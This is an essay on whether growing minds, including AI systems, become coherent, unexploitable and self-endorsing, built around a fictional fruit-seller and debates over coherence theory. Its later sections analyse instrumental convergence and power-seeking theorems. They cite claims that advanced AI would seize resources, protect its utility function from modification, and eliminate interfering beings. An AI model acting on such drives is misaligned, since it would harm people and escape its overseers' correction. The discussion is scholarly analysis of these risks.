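# Do growing minds become coherent, unexploitable and self-endorsing, or only more capable?

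## What would it mean for a growing mind to become coherent?

In the study of rational choice, a mind is coherent to the extent that its beliefs, preferences and actions fit together. Its capability is the range and difficulty of what it can achieve. Children, companies, sciences and AI systems all become more capable as they grow. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether they also become more coherent, and about whether enough growth would make any of them ideally coherent. Some of this disagreement is substantive, and some arises because people use "coherence" to mean several things.

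Nell keeps a fruit stall. She likes strawberries more than apples, apples more than cherries, and cherries more than strawberries. One morning she has a box of cherries, and a customer offers her a box of apples for the cherries plus ten cents. She prefers apples, so she agrees. He then offers strawberries for the apples plus ten cents, and after that the original cherries for the strawberries plus ten cents. She agrees each time and ends up with the box she started with, thirty cents poorer, and he can repeat the same trades tomorrow.

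Nell also pays anyone who threatens her. A man says he'll wreck her stall, which would cost her $200, unless she gives him $20. Paying him makes sense taken by itself, but word gets around, and people who would have left her alone if she were known for refusing now come to threaten her every week. Finally, when her accounts are $300 short, she stops looking for the error after ten minutes, though another hour would have shown her that a supplier had charged her twice.

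Decision theorists usually describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a single fixed scale that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Suppose strawberries get 10, apples 6 and cherries 2. A ticket with an even chance of strawberries or cherries then has an expected utility, or probability-weighted average, of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as a sure box of apples. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so it would have no preference between the ticket and the apples. No such scale fits Nell, because strawberries would need a higher number than apples, apples than cherries, and cherries than strawberries, so strawberries would need a higher number than themselves.

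Her fruit trades are a clear case of exploitation, because she accepts each deal but together they leave her worse off by her own standards. Economists call this kind of exploitation a money pump. The threats are a less clear case. Each payment is better for Nell than losing the stall, and she is worse off only compared with how she would have done if nobody had expected her to pay. Nobody exploits her over the accounts, but she misses something she wanted and could have had.

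If Nell thinks all this over, she might be ashamed of the circular trades and want to stop, or she might decide that paying off thugs is prudent and stand by it. Self-endorsement is a mind's approval, on reflection, of its own goals, beliefs and ways of thinking. It need not accompany the properties described above. A person can be at peace with habits that drain her, or be impossible to cheat and still wish she wanted different things.

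### Two views of where growth leads

On one view, minds get closer to an ideal with none of Nell's failures as they become more capable. Each failure leaves her with less of what she wants, so she has a reason to fix it once she notices it. A more capable Nell notices more of them and is better able to fix them. Real minds may never reach the ideal, but on this view they get close enough that it becomes a good guide to what very capable minds do.

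On the other view, minds keep gaining capability without end, while the ideal stays far off or never gets a definite meaning. Kaarel Hänni, posting as kaarelh (2025), defends a version of this view in *An Advent of Thought*, a series of notes with titles such as "confusion isn't going away" and "thinking (ever better) will continue". He gives a typical claim in the series a probability of 0.85 or more, though he admits that he kept many titles hyperbolic and expects some of the claims to turn out to be nonsense. In a separate comment, he says that probably no "rich" thinking skill has a ceiling that any finite mind could come near. A skill is rich, roughly, if its domain raises a wide enough range of mathematical questions or has enough to do with people, including oneself. On this view, however good a mathematician gets, it is still possible to be much better at mathematics.

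Calling the ideal far off is a different complaint from calling it undefined, though. If it is far off, a mind might still be heading towards it, and we can ask how far it has to go, but neither idea makes sense if the ideal is undefined. kaarelh leans towards calling it undefined when he suggests that a mind's options may keep multiplying as it takes up one project after another, plausibly with no single direction throughout.

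### Measuring down from an ideal and up from a rock

*Counting-down vs counting-up coherence* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, 2022) introduces two terms that make the disagreement easier to state. Counting-down coherence is the absence of waste and exploitability. We assess it by starting from a perfectly efficient agent and subtracting for everything the actual mind gets wrong. Examples include walking past a $20 bill on the pavement, pushing and pulling on a door handle at the same time, and losing time by switching back and forth between two tasks when finishing one first would have been just as good. Nell's circular trades and abandoned accounts also count against it.

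His list also includes any departure from maximising expected utility, because he argues that such departures leave a mind open to exploitation. That claim is much stronger than the example of Nell's fruit can support, because her preferences are circular, and an agent can fail to maximise expected utility without having circular preferences.

Counting-up coherence instead measures how far a mind has risen above a rock, which achieves nothing. It depends on what skills, concepts and habits the mind has, and how much they accomplish together. tsvibt gives the example of a farmer who rotates crops, reroutes irrigation, breaks up soil and spreads fertiliser. These actions work in different ways, but all of them raise the yield. Another example is a construction crew. Trenches, poured concrete and bare studs are mostly useless as a home, but each stage makes the next one possible until there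 is a house. A third is a person determined to break a branch. A gust of wind might snap it by luck, but the person will manage it even when hungry, short of sleep or blindfolded, and will find a saw if need be.

The same improvement can often be described both ways. tsvibt imagines someone holding an object that is heavier on one side. Her hand muscles adjust for the imbalance, but later she pushes the object out over the edge of a table because it looks symmetrical, and it falls. If she had used what her hand had adjusted for when planning where to push the object, one could say that she had avoided a waste and a contradiction, or that she had gained an ability. tsvibt also proposes that enough counting-up coherence starts to look like counting-down coherence. That would support the first view, but it doesn't follow from the definitions, because a mind could keep gaining abilities and still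 have plenty of waste, as a growing farm can.

Both measures use a remote starting point, and a nearer one is often more useful. Relative coherence is how well a mind's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of those same parts would allow. Absolute coherence is how much the mind gets its parts to do together, regardless of what it leaves unused. An infant can do perhaps five things, and it uses them rather well to get fed when hungry and to sleep when tired. An adult can do thousands of things but misses many chances to combine them better. The adult has far more absolute coherence but quite possibly less relative coherence.

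Learning can even make a mind more capable but less coherent. Suppose someone reads a textbook quickly, picks up some theorems and can now do the exercises. She couldn't prove the theorems, doesn't see how they relate to the rest of what she knows, and wouldn't notice when one of them would help outside the book. She's better at mathematics than she was last week, but a larger share of her mathematical knowledge now goes unused.

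Evolution shows that relative coherence is a modest standard. tsvibt points out that if a single mutation arises occasionally and makes its carriers much fitter, it will probably soon spread through the species. So at any given time few such improvements may remain, with exceptions such as mutations whose advantage is too weak to stand out from random noise. Relative to single mutations, then, the genome is largely coherent. But the giraffe's laryngeal nerve still runs down the neck and back up, and no lion has retractable steel claws. A designer free to rewrite the whole genome could improve both the nerve and the claws, but no series of small advantageous steps leads to those designs.

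People who measure coherence run into the same ambiguity. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote a paper on whether AI models become a "hot mess" as they get more capable. In the discussion of a critique, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the Anthropic paper's authors concedes that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the team had studied something closer to "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors when it attempts a task again. This is separate from how many errors the model makes, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent in this sense.

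### More than the absence of clashes

The textbook reader's new theorems don't contradict anything she believes. They just don't connect with it. Most philosophical accounts of coherence have no room for that difference, according to Fogal and Risberg (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, an article in the *Philosophical Review*. They start from nine small sets of attitudes, and three of the sets are enough to make the point:

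- a preference for strawberries over apples, for apples over cherries, and for strawberries over cherries;
- a preference for strawberries over apples, for apples over cherries, and for cherries over strawberries;
- a preference for strawberries over apples, for *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*, and for talking with people over talking with parrots.

The preferences in the first set fit together. Those in the second set, Nell's, conflict with one another, and those in the third are unrelated. If coherence is only the absence of incoherence, the first and third sets are equally coherent, which seems wrong.

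Fogal and Risberg attribute this to a mistake about opposites. They argue that coherence and incoherence are opposites like pleasure and pain, with a neutral region in between. A foot massage, for example, can be neither pleasurable nor painful. A physical object, by contrast, has to be either visible or invisible, because "invisible" just means "not visible". They nickname the mistake after Schopenhauer, who held that pleasure is only the removal of pain. His view makes it hard to say how a good conversation differs from the end of a migraine.

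Fogal and Risberg find the mistake in both of the leading theories. According to one, rationality consists of prohibitions on clashing combinations, such as circular preferences. Neither the strawberry set nor the *Star Wars* set breaks a prohibition, so the theory doesn't distinguish between them. According to the other, a set is incoherent when at least one attitude in it must fail in some way. If someone believes both that it's raining and that it isn't, one of the beliefs must be false. The natural counterpart is that at least one attitude in a coherent set must succeed, but Fogal and Risberg have a counterexample. A man intends to cause himself pain, believes that he can only do so by hurting someone else, and intends to hurt someone else. His attitudes fit together very well, but the belief may be false, and he may have no good reason for either intention.

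They propose that attitudes support or oppose one another to varying degrees. A set of attitudes is coherent to the extent that its members support each other, incoherent to the extent that they oppose each other, and neutral if they do neither. They call attitudes that play no part in either relation "junk". To find out what a set supports, they suggest supposing that there were decisive reasons for the attitudes in it and asking what else those reasons would favour. For example, decisive reasons to prefer strawberries to apples and apples to cherries would also favour preferring strawberries to cherries, but would have no bearing on attitudes about parrots.

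A defender of the prohibition theory can reply that there are two notions of coherence, a weak one that only requires no clashes and a strong one that requires support, and that the theory is about the weak one. Fogal and Risberg answer that opposites like coherent and incoherent usually share a scale, as tall and short share height, so a theory that gets strong coherence wrong has probably got incoherence wrong too. This is the least secure step in their case, because someone could keep the prohibitions and add a separate theory of support. But the strawberry set and the *Star Wars* set differ whichever theory is right, and that difference is what matters for growing minds.

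The distinction matters because the easiest way for a mind to avoid clashes is to contain very little. A rock has no circular preferences, and Nell could get rid of hers by ceasing to care about fruit. So anyone who says that growth makes minds coherent has to say whether the mind's parts clash less or support each other more, and only the second sounds much like growth. The philosophers' distinction roughly matches the one between counting down and counting up, but there are differences. Walking past a $20 bill lowers counting-down coherence and needn't involve any clash of attitudes. Mutual support also isn't the same as achievement. A committed conspiracy theorist's views may support one another better than those of a teenager who got the same ideas from TikTok, as Fogal and Risberg observe, but that doesn't bring the theorist any closer to the truth.

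On their account, a set of attitudes can be coherent to some degree and incoherent to some degree at once, and it is coherent on balance if the first degree is greater. A growing mind can therefore accumulate both support and opposition among its attitudes. They don't offer a formula for adding up the amounts of support and opposition, and they leave open whether numbers can represent those amounts at all.

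### Four claims that sound alike

"Nell is getting more coherent as she gets better at her job" could mean that she has improved, that she has fewer flaws, that her flaws are a smaller share of what she does, or that she is nearing a limit. Made-up figures show how much these meanings differ. Suppose that every year the number of jobs she takes on doubles, while the number within her reach quadruples because every new skill and contact opens up several more. Suppose also that each year she botches five jobs plus one in twenty of all those she takes on.

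| Year | Jobs taken on | Jobs botched | Share botched | Jobs within reach | Share of those taken on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 4,000 | 5% |
| 3 | 400 | 25 | 6.3% | 16,000 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 45 | 5.6% | 64,000 | 1.3% |

Nell improves every year by any ordinary standard, but she also has more flaws every year. Her flaws are a shrinking share of her work, so someone who samples it at random will find her more and more impressive. That share will never drop below 5%, however, and each year she falls further behind an ideal stallholder who takes every job within reach.

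The figures could have moved in the opposite direction. If Nell closed the stall, she would have no flaws to count, but no capability either. The textbook reader improves while using a smaller share of what she knows. Even a falling share of flaws can mislead, because someone can trigger some flaws repeatedly. If the customer with the cherries can come back a thousand times a day, one bad habit in ten thousand is enough to empty the till.

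The claim that a growing mind nears a limit needs the most support, because it requires a limit that stays fixed while the mind changes. kaarelh allows that some purposes come with a bounded score, and that for those it makes sense to say a mind is getting close to the best possible performance. He also considers a possible limit for mathematics, which is the device that works out mathematics the fastest among all those that can be specified in a given number of bits. He doesn't accept even this as a ceiling on mathematical skill, because such a device would probably soon start to reprogram its own thinking and might never stop.

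## Why would a flawed mind want to become more powerful?

Nell has a reason to fix her flaws, but it takes a further step to conclude that she has a reason to become more powerful. Writers who accept that step usually argue for it in pieces. The version below puts the pieces together, so it is a reconstruction and not anyone's own wording:

1. A mind has a flaw. It accepts deals that drain it, handles other agents badly, or gives up on problems it could have solved.
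2. The flaw costs the mind something it values.
3. The mind can notice this.
4. More power would reduce the cost.
5. So the mind has a reason to seek more power.

Power here means anything that lets a mind do more, such as money, tools, allies, skills and time to think. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similarly broad idea. It says the "basic drives" that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects in AI agents with almost any goal "tend to increase agents' general influence and freedom of action".

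The argument is attractive because it relies only on the mind's own standards. Nell already prefers having the thirty cents, so nobody has to persuade her that they matter. But the argument establishes only that she has a reason to seek power, and other reasons may outweigh it.

Whether more power would reduce Nell's losses depends on the kind of power. A friend in the police would make threats against her less frightening, and a part-time bookkeeper would find the supplier's double charge. A bigger stall would do neither. If she doubles her income but keeps her habits, a customer who used to cheat her out of 5% of it still gets 5%, which is now twice as much money, though she can bear the loss more easily.

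One participant in online debates about coherence points out that people try to become capable by earning money, making friends with powerful people and taking courses. They try to become coherent in quite different ways, such as going for long walks to reflect on what they've really wanted, trying very different things to see if they like them, or taking a lot of psychedelic mushrooms.

### A model in which resources always help

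There is a mathematical argument that power helps agents with almost any goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen (also known as tsvibt) and Soares built a simple model of an agent that needs resources to get what it wants. They did this to test instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources.

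The universe in their model consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a set of resources to divide among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on which resources it puts there. Actions can use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, because an agent may need it to convert other resources into something useful. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds these up:

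U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

It then follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total.

There may be a region the agent doesn't care about, where nothing that happens affects its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" in a region as a plan that eventually returns every resource it uses and also yields some new resource. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. If there is a cheap lunch that only needs resources the agent's best plan can spare, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This result is weak, because another plan that leaves the region alone might be equally good. Their next, stronger theorem shows that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then *every* best plan takes them.

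For example, suppose an agent cares only about building houses in a town. It can build 50 without clay from a nearby meadow and 60 with it, and digging up the clay has no permanent drawbacks. Every best plan includes digging up the meadow. Now suppose the agent also likes the meadow a little, so that the difference between the meadow's best and worst states is worth 8 houses to it. It still digs, because 60 is more than 50 + 8. If the difference were worth 15 houses, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might leave the meadow alone.

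Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* positions, and each position holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in a region, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns that position into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about those in some regions than others.

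Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region at all, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them. Then every best plan burns everything in the neglected region, except perhaps one bit. If a plan left two bits there and a 0 somewhere else, the agent could get more of what it wants by burning one of the two bits and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1, so the plan wouldn't be the best one. The agent doesn't leave a region alone just because it cares about it, either. It leaves at most one 0 there, because with two it could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

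The paper partly replies to writers who expected powerful AI systems to ignore humans or trade with them peacefully. An agent in the model trades, but only as long as trading gets it more than taking would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to people who already find the idea obvious.

The model supports the claim that power helps, but its agent isn't flawed in the way Nell is. It always finds the best plan, which, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, more or less requires omniscience. Extra resources can't hurt such an agent, because it can always leave them unused, but they can hurt Nell. A fuller till attracts more threats, and a wider range of fruit gives her more ways to trade in circles. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited powers of thought, including any incentive such agents have "to become more rational",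 to future research. So their theorems are about a mind that lacks only resources, while the mind in the argument about flaws also uses its resources badly.

The online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that instrumental convergence may look very different, if it appears at all, in systems without unchangeable final goals.

### Being useful and being sought

Owning the whole market square would help Nell with almost any plan for selling fruit, but it doesn't follow that she'll try to buy it. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow criticises discussions of instrumental convergence by separating two theses that are easily confused. The first is that power would be useful for a relevant range of possible goals. The second adds that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it.

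The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises an idea that combines both theses. It is roughly that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence will pursue power". The second thesis does not follow from the first alone. An agent might find power useful but not worth what it would have to give up, object to the methods of getting it, or have an easier way to reach its goal. In the model, the agent always seizes useful resources because it has no reasons except those in its utility function and never fails to act on them.

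The argument about flaws has the same gap. If Nell could stop paying off the thugs by talking to her neighbours for an afternoon, she'd be foolish to raise a private army, even though an army would also work. Her reason for seeking power isn't enough to predict that she'll seek it. We'd also need to know what her alternatives are and how hard they are.

It can also be unclear what seeking more power would amount to. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals is at least partly true. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what agents do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. Suppose Nell can afford either a second stall or a law course. The stall would bring in more money, and the course would make her harder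 to cheat. If neither gives her more power overall, we can't predict her choice by assuming she'll take the more powerful option. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mostly avoid this problem because a cheap lunch adds to an agent's resources without taking any away, whereas Nell usually has to give something up.

### Do almost all values ask for growth?

kaarelh makes a stronger claim than any of these theorems. He thinks that almost any values ask a mind to keep becoming more capable, however far it has already come. It has problems to solve and projects to advance, and capability helps with both. Some of its projects may even consist in becoming smarter, as when people care about mathematics or philosophy for its own sake. Because he expects interesting problems never to run out, he doesn't expect the reasons for growth to run out either. He does allow that many minds may think it right to grow slowly.

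He makes an exception for values that a finite task would satisfy. For example, a being might want most of the planets in the galaxy to become diamond. It could build some fairly dumb probes to do this, launch them, and eliminate every intelligent being that might interfere, including itself. It would have no use for thinking after that. But it would first have to become very capable to build the probes, so this case is an exception only to the claim that minds have reason to grow forever.

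kaarelh considers such values strange and unlikely, but he doesn't say how we should count values, and without a way to count them it's hard to assess "almost any". He attributes the pattern to certain logical facts about values, concedes that one could well be confused about those, and defers the details to later notes. I think ordinary human values leave the matter open.

Someone who wants a nice garden could stop learning once the roses are healthy, but many gardeners go on to breed new varieties and read about soil. Such a goal is finite if the person treats it as a job to finish rather than something to get better at.

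### Minds that might not seek power

Suppose Nell never notices that her trades go in circles, because each swap looks good when she makes it. Then her flaw gives her no reason she could act on. She might notice only that she's short of money at the end of the month. That would give her a reason to want more income, but a higher income could make her losses easier to overlook.

A mind like this might still lose out to others. *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, another online essay, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with roughly this argument about superintelligence. A mind that gets stuck and gives up can't be the most capable mind possible, because someone could later build a more relentless and resourceful one. This argument concerns which minds will eventually exist if people keep building them, and doesn't give the mind that gave up any reason to change.

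Modest goals are a more serious difficulty for the argument. If Nell only wants to pay her rent and go home by three, and she already manages both, her flaws deprive her of very little that she values. But some goals only sound modest. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, mentions a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed, alongside others that want as many paperclips or diamonds as possible. Making sure that nothing ever releases the button could take guards, spare parts and a defence against asteroids.

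So it also matters how certain the mind wants to be of reaching its goal. If Nell is content with a 95% chance of making the rent, she can stop once she has some savings. If she cares about every further tenth of a percent, she always has a reason to save more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Herbert Simon's proposal for agents that "satisfice", or accept any plan that passes some threshold. Such an agent doesn't need to seek more power than its threshold requires, but it may still do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would make an AI system safe, because building a powerful agent to do the job is itself a very reliable way to pass the threshold.

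A third mind might see its flaws and want more power, but fear that growth would change it. Many goals give a mind some reason for this fear. A system that wants paperclips can predict that there will be fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Suppose Nell could improve her stall by 10%, at some risk of becoming a person who no longer cares about fruit. If she gives no value to what that person would achieve, the improvement is worth it only if the risk is below about 9%, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. If the improvement doubled what she could do, she could accept a risk of up to 50%.

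kaarelh takes this danger seriously. He thinks there should be a field that studies how to become smarter "without killing/losing oneself too much", and he expects some ways of growing to be safer than others even when they bring the same gain in capability. His examples include doing algebraic geometry, starting to use probability, and adding artificial neurons to one's brain and training them to help with mathematics. But he also seems to worry about changing too little. In a half-joking footnote, he says that if he doesn't come to think he was wrong about major things in his notes within a few years, he should seriously consider regarding himself as dead.

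### Growth without a wish for power

A mind might also keep growing without wanting to. tsvibt argued in January 2023 that a strong mind can't operate without continuing to learn. He reasons that if a mind understands much more than those around it, it can't have copied all that understanding from them and must have produced a lot of it itself. Something about the mind, then, makes it produce new understanding, and he argues that this will be hard to separate from the mind's everyday work. If so, the mind will keep learning for as long as it works.

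He mostly argues that the two are hard to separate. One reason is that people can create a mind without understanding how it learns. Evolution produced human brains, but if human evolution stopped tomorrow, scientists would keep making discoveries, because the brain has its own ways of learning. A mind also learns how to learn, so its makers can't turn off all its learning by switching off the process they designed.

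Using an old idea in a new situation often involves changing it. Chess players learn to develop their pieces quickly, for instance, but sometimes the best move blocks their own bishop because it stops an opponent's important plan. To find that move, a player has to work out what "good development" means in that position, and tsvibt thinks much of creativity is work of this kind. He also describes how early scribes wrote down words with whatever symbols they had, sometimes using a symbol for its sound instead of its meaning. Each scribe was only trying to record speech, but their small solutions seem to have added up to new scripts.

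tsvibt offers these considerations as suggestions, and he accepts that one can separate learning from operation in the AI systems of the time. If developers stop adjusting a network, it continues to run without improving. He also considers a mind that adapts its ideas to each new situation and then forgets what it worked out. He calls this imaginable but "delicate" and probably unnatural.

A commenter objects that modern neural networks seem to do a lot of reasoning and then throw it away instead of saving it, so perhaps the separation is neither delicate nor unnatural. tsvibt replies that when humans perform certain language tasks, they do something crucial to their intelligence that language models don't do, even when the models perform well on the same tasks. On his view, then, the networks never do the kind of thinking he has in mind, so they can't be discarding it.

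This reply saves his claim but makes it harder to test. Good performance no longer shows that a system is doing the relevant kind of thinking, and tsvibt doesn't say in the exchange what would. The commenter's objection gets stronger the more hard, original work networks can do without lasting changes to themselves.

Even if tsvibt is right, it doesn't follow that a strong mind's flaws will go away. The mind keeps gaining understanding, but like the textbook reader, it may leave a growing share of that understanding unused.

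### Repair or expand?

Suppose Nell does notice her circular trades, wants more money, and isn't afraid of growing. She might still have a good reason to put off fixing the flaw. Say her stall earns 100 a month and she loses 5% of that to the customer with the cherries. A course that would cure her of circular trading costs 200. It would save her 5 a month, so it would take 40 months to pay for itself.

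She could expand the stall instead. An expansion always costs twice her monthly income and raises that income by 10%. At her current size it costs 200 and brings in an extra 10 a month, of which she keeps 9.5, so it pays for itself in about 21 months. If she can afford only one of the two and goes by the quicker payback, she expands. The choice may look different once she has grown:

| Monthly income | Cost of repair | Monthly saving | Repair pays back in | Expansion pays back in | Comes first |
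| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 5 | 40 months | 21 months | Expansion |
| 400 | 200 | 20 | 10 months | 21 months | Repair |
| 400 | 800 | 20 | 40 months | 21 months | Expansion |

If the price of the course stays at 200, the course becomes the better choice after seven expansions, when her income passes 190. If the price rises in proportion to her income, the course always takes 40 months to pay for itself and is never the better choice. If she lost 10% of her income instead of 5%, the course would pay for itself in 20 months and an expansion in about 22, so she'd take the course straight away.

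Someone replying to kaarelh similarly argues that any mind has limited effort to spend, and may get more of what it wants by using its somewhat incoherent parts as they are than by fixing them. The commenter adds that the more open-ended a mind's values are, the more sense it makes to invest in coherence early.

Nell's figures support this, even if the course gets more expensive as she grows. If she puts all the money she keeps into expansions, she needs about 2.1 months to save for each one with the leak and 2 months without it. Taking the course first delays her expansions by about 2.1 months, but each one then takes about a tenth of a month less to save for. She catches up after twenty expansions, or about three and a half years, and stays ahead. So always choosing the quicker payback is a mistake if she plans to keep the stall for decades.

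But this assumes the cure lasts. Suppose the price of the cure rises because the business has more staff, and new employees trade in circles until they take the course too. Then each expansion costs an extra tenth of the price of curing the whole business, so Nell needs 2.2 months' income to expand if she cures everyone. She needs only 2.1 if she puts up with the leak, so she grows faster if she never fixes the flaw.

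## Does removing flaws one by one bring a mind close to an ideal?

Nell's sums can show that a flaw is never worth fixing. Several writers nevertheless expect flaws to disappear from minds that can rebuild themselves, or that someone else designs or selects for success. Some expect capable minds to move towards an ideal, usually an expected utility maximiser. Others claim only that we will find no flaws in a mind much more capable than ours, which could be true even if that mind had thousands of them.

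### One scale for conflicting goals

Omohundro (2008) argues that any sufficiently advanced AI system with goals will model its own workings and improve itself. He expects it to clarify its goals in the process, express them as a utility function, and try to make its actions approximate the ideal of rational economic behaviour. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

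*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a talk he gave on the same argument, uses the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. To choose an action, the program needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Without a fixed exchange rate, it might give up three chess wins for one checkers win in the morning, then give up that checkers win for two chess wins in the afternoon. It would end up with one fewer chess win and nothing gained at checkers. If it had always valued a checkers win at 2.5 chess wins, it would have refused both trades.

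This is a definite ideal, and Omohundro gives a reason to think it would stay fixed. He expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though some exceptional ones will want to change theirs. If he's right, a mind that has settled on a utility function will generally keep it, and we can ask how close the mind is to maximising it.

But a scale doesn't make the program good at either game. Its priorities could be perfectly consistent while it still misses most of the good moves. The argument also relies on theorems about rational preference, and a real mind may not meet their assumptions.

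### No flaw that we could have predicted

Yudkowsky makes a more modest claim in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He argues that violations of the rules of probability and decision theory correspond to behaviour that is destructive or "dominated", meaning that some alternative does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. Strong and general enough optimisation should remove dominated behaviour whenever a better alternative is easy to compute. That should include any violation simple enough for a human to predict, so, other things being equal, we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any particular violation in a highly optimised agent.

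Suppose we could rank Nell's flaws by how many hours of thought it takes to find them. Her customers can find flaws that take up to an hour, and she has already fixed every flaw that takes up to ten, so they will find none. She may still have a thousand flaws that take a hundred hours each, and a cleverer rival could find those. Even if she gained another thousand of them every year through her business, she would still look flawless to her customers.

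The claim is also about prediction. A customer who sees in the evening that Nell bought too many cherries may not have been able to predict it that morning.

The claim would matter a lot if true, because nobody weaker than such an agent could count on it making a particular mistake. But the claim only compares two minds, so we can't infer from it how far either is from an ideal. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computation, if its makers keep it from improving itself or building successors. He has given a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

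Elsewhere he gives the ideal a larger role. The online essay *Agency and Coherence* quotes him comparing coherent thought to the photons in a laser. When someone does a long piece of arithmetic correctly, each step obeys a local rule, and together the steps produce a true result about numbers, even though nothing in her head checks each statement against all the numbers. He thinks something similar happens when training stops a mind from trading five apples for something, that thing for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. The mind's pieces become locally consistent, and together they form what he calls an imperfect shadow of a higher structure, utility.

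On this picture, the ideal can explain much of what a mind does even if the mind never reaches it. The comparison is less helpful for explaining how minds get the right local rules. Any number of valid steps in arithmetic will preserve truth, but Nell's fruit trades each looked like an improvement and together lost her thirty cents. If she checked every trade against one fixed price list, trades that each looked like an improvement would leave her better off overall. Part of the dispute is whether growth gives minds anything like a complete price list.

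### An incentive to reform

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has objected that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground, for example, behaves optimally under a utility function that gives a 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and a 0 to everything else. If even this creature counts as coherent, the prediction that minds will become coherent seems to rule out no behaviour.

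Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a prediction can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that whether a creature is coherent depends on what it actually wants and believes, even if an observer can invent a flattering explanation for its behaviour. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something, so we'd expect their car to drive off eventually.

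She also gives the example of a software assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership for the morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. An assistant that simply liked this sequence of purchases would have nothing to fix. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and has weighed the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change its policy.

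Grace describes three ways such incentives can change minds. A mind may reform itself, its makers may reform it or select a better one, or it may lose to more coherent competitors. She focuses on the first and says she hasn't thought the others through.

She also guesses that the reforms would leave a creature much like its old self, only less conflicted. If it is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it's more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would probably also have more effect on the world, just as a company gets more done without three chief executives taking turns to undo each other's policies.

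None of this requires the reforms to finish. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the force is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that well-designed computers have quickly done other things that took humans just as long. A mind that steadily fixes its flaws can also stay well short of an ideal. Suppose Nell fixes a fifth of her flaws every year and picks up ten new ones as the business changes. If she starts with 100, she has 90 after one year and 82 after two. The number keeps falling towards 50 but never below it, because at 50 the fifth she fixes equals the ten she picks up.

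It's also unclear why an incoherent mind should want to reform. Suppose Nell values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2, and will buy or sell at either price. She'll pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. She is a dollar poorer, but she was indifferent to each trade, so her preferences seem to imply that a dollar more or less makes no difference. Why should she think her mistake was losing the dollar rather than wanting to keep it?

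In practice, people don't seem to reason like this. When they notice that they've lost money for nothing, they trust that judgement more than the odd preference that led to it. Grace concedes in a note that she isn't sure a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, but she guesses that such creatures often do. So the argument is strongest for minds like ours, which hold some preferences firmly enough to use them to correct others.

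### Selection against waste

Competition can remove wasteful minds even if none of them wants to change. *Agency and Coherence*, whose author calls it "spitballing", describes an imaginary population of self-copying creatures with random reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some creatures turn A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others take an unreliable route to a situation when a more reliable one exists. A few have reflexes that never lead back to an earlier situation, so they reach particular situations more often. When one of those situations helps a creature reproduce, the reflexes that lead to it spread.

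The pressure to become coherent increases once some creatures are coherent, because they can look for incoherent ones and live off them. Rocks and weather expose a bad reflex only occasionally, by accident. The essay adds that developers mostly train AI models in isolation, without hostile agents of this kind, so the models are under less pressure.

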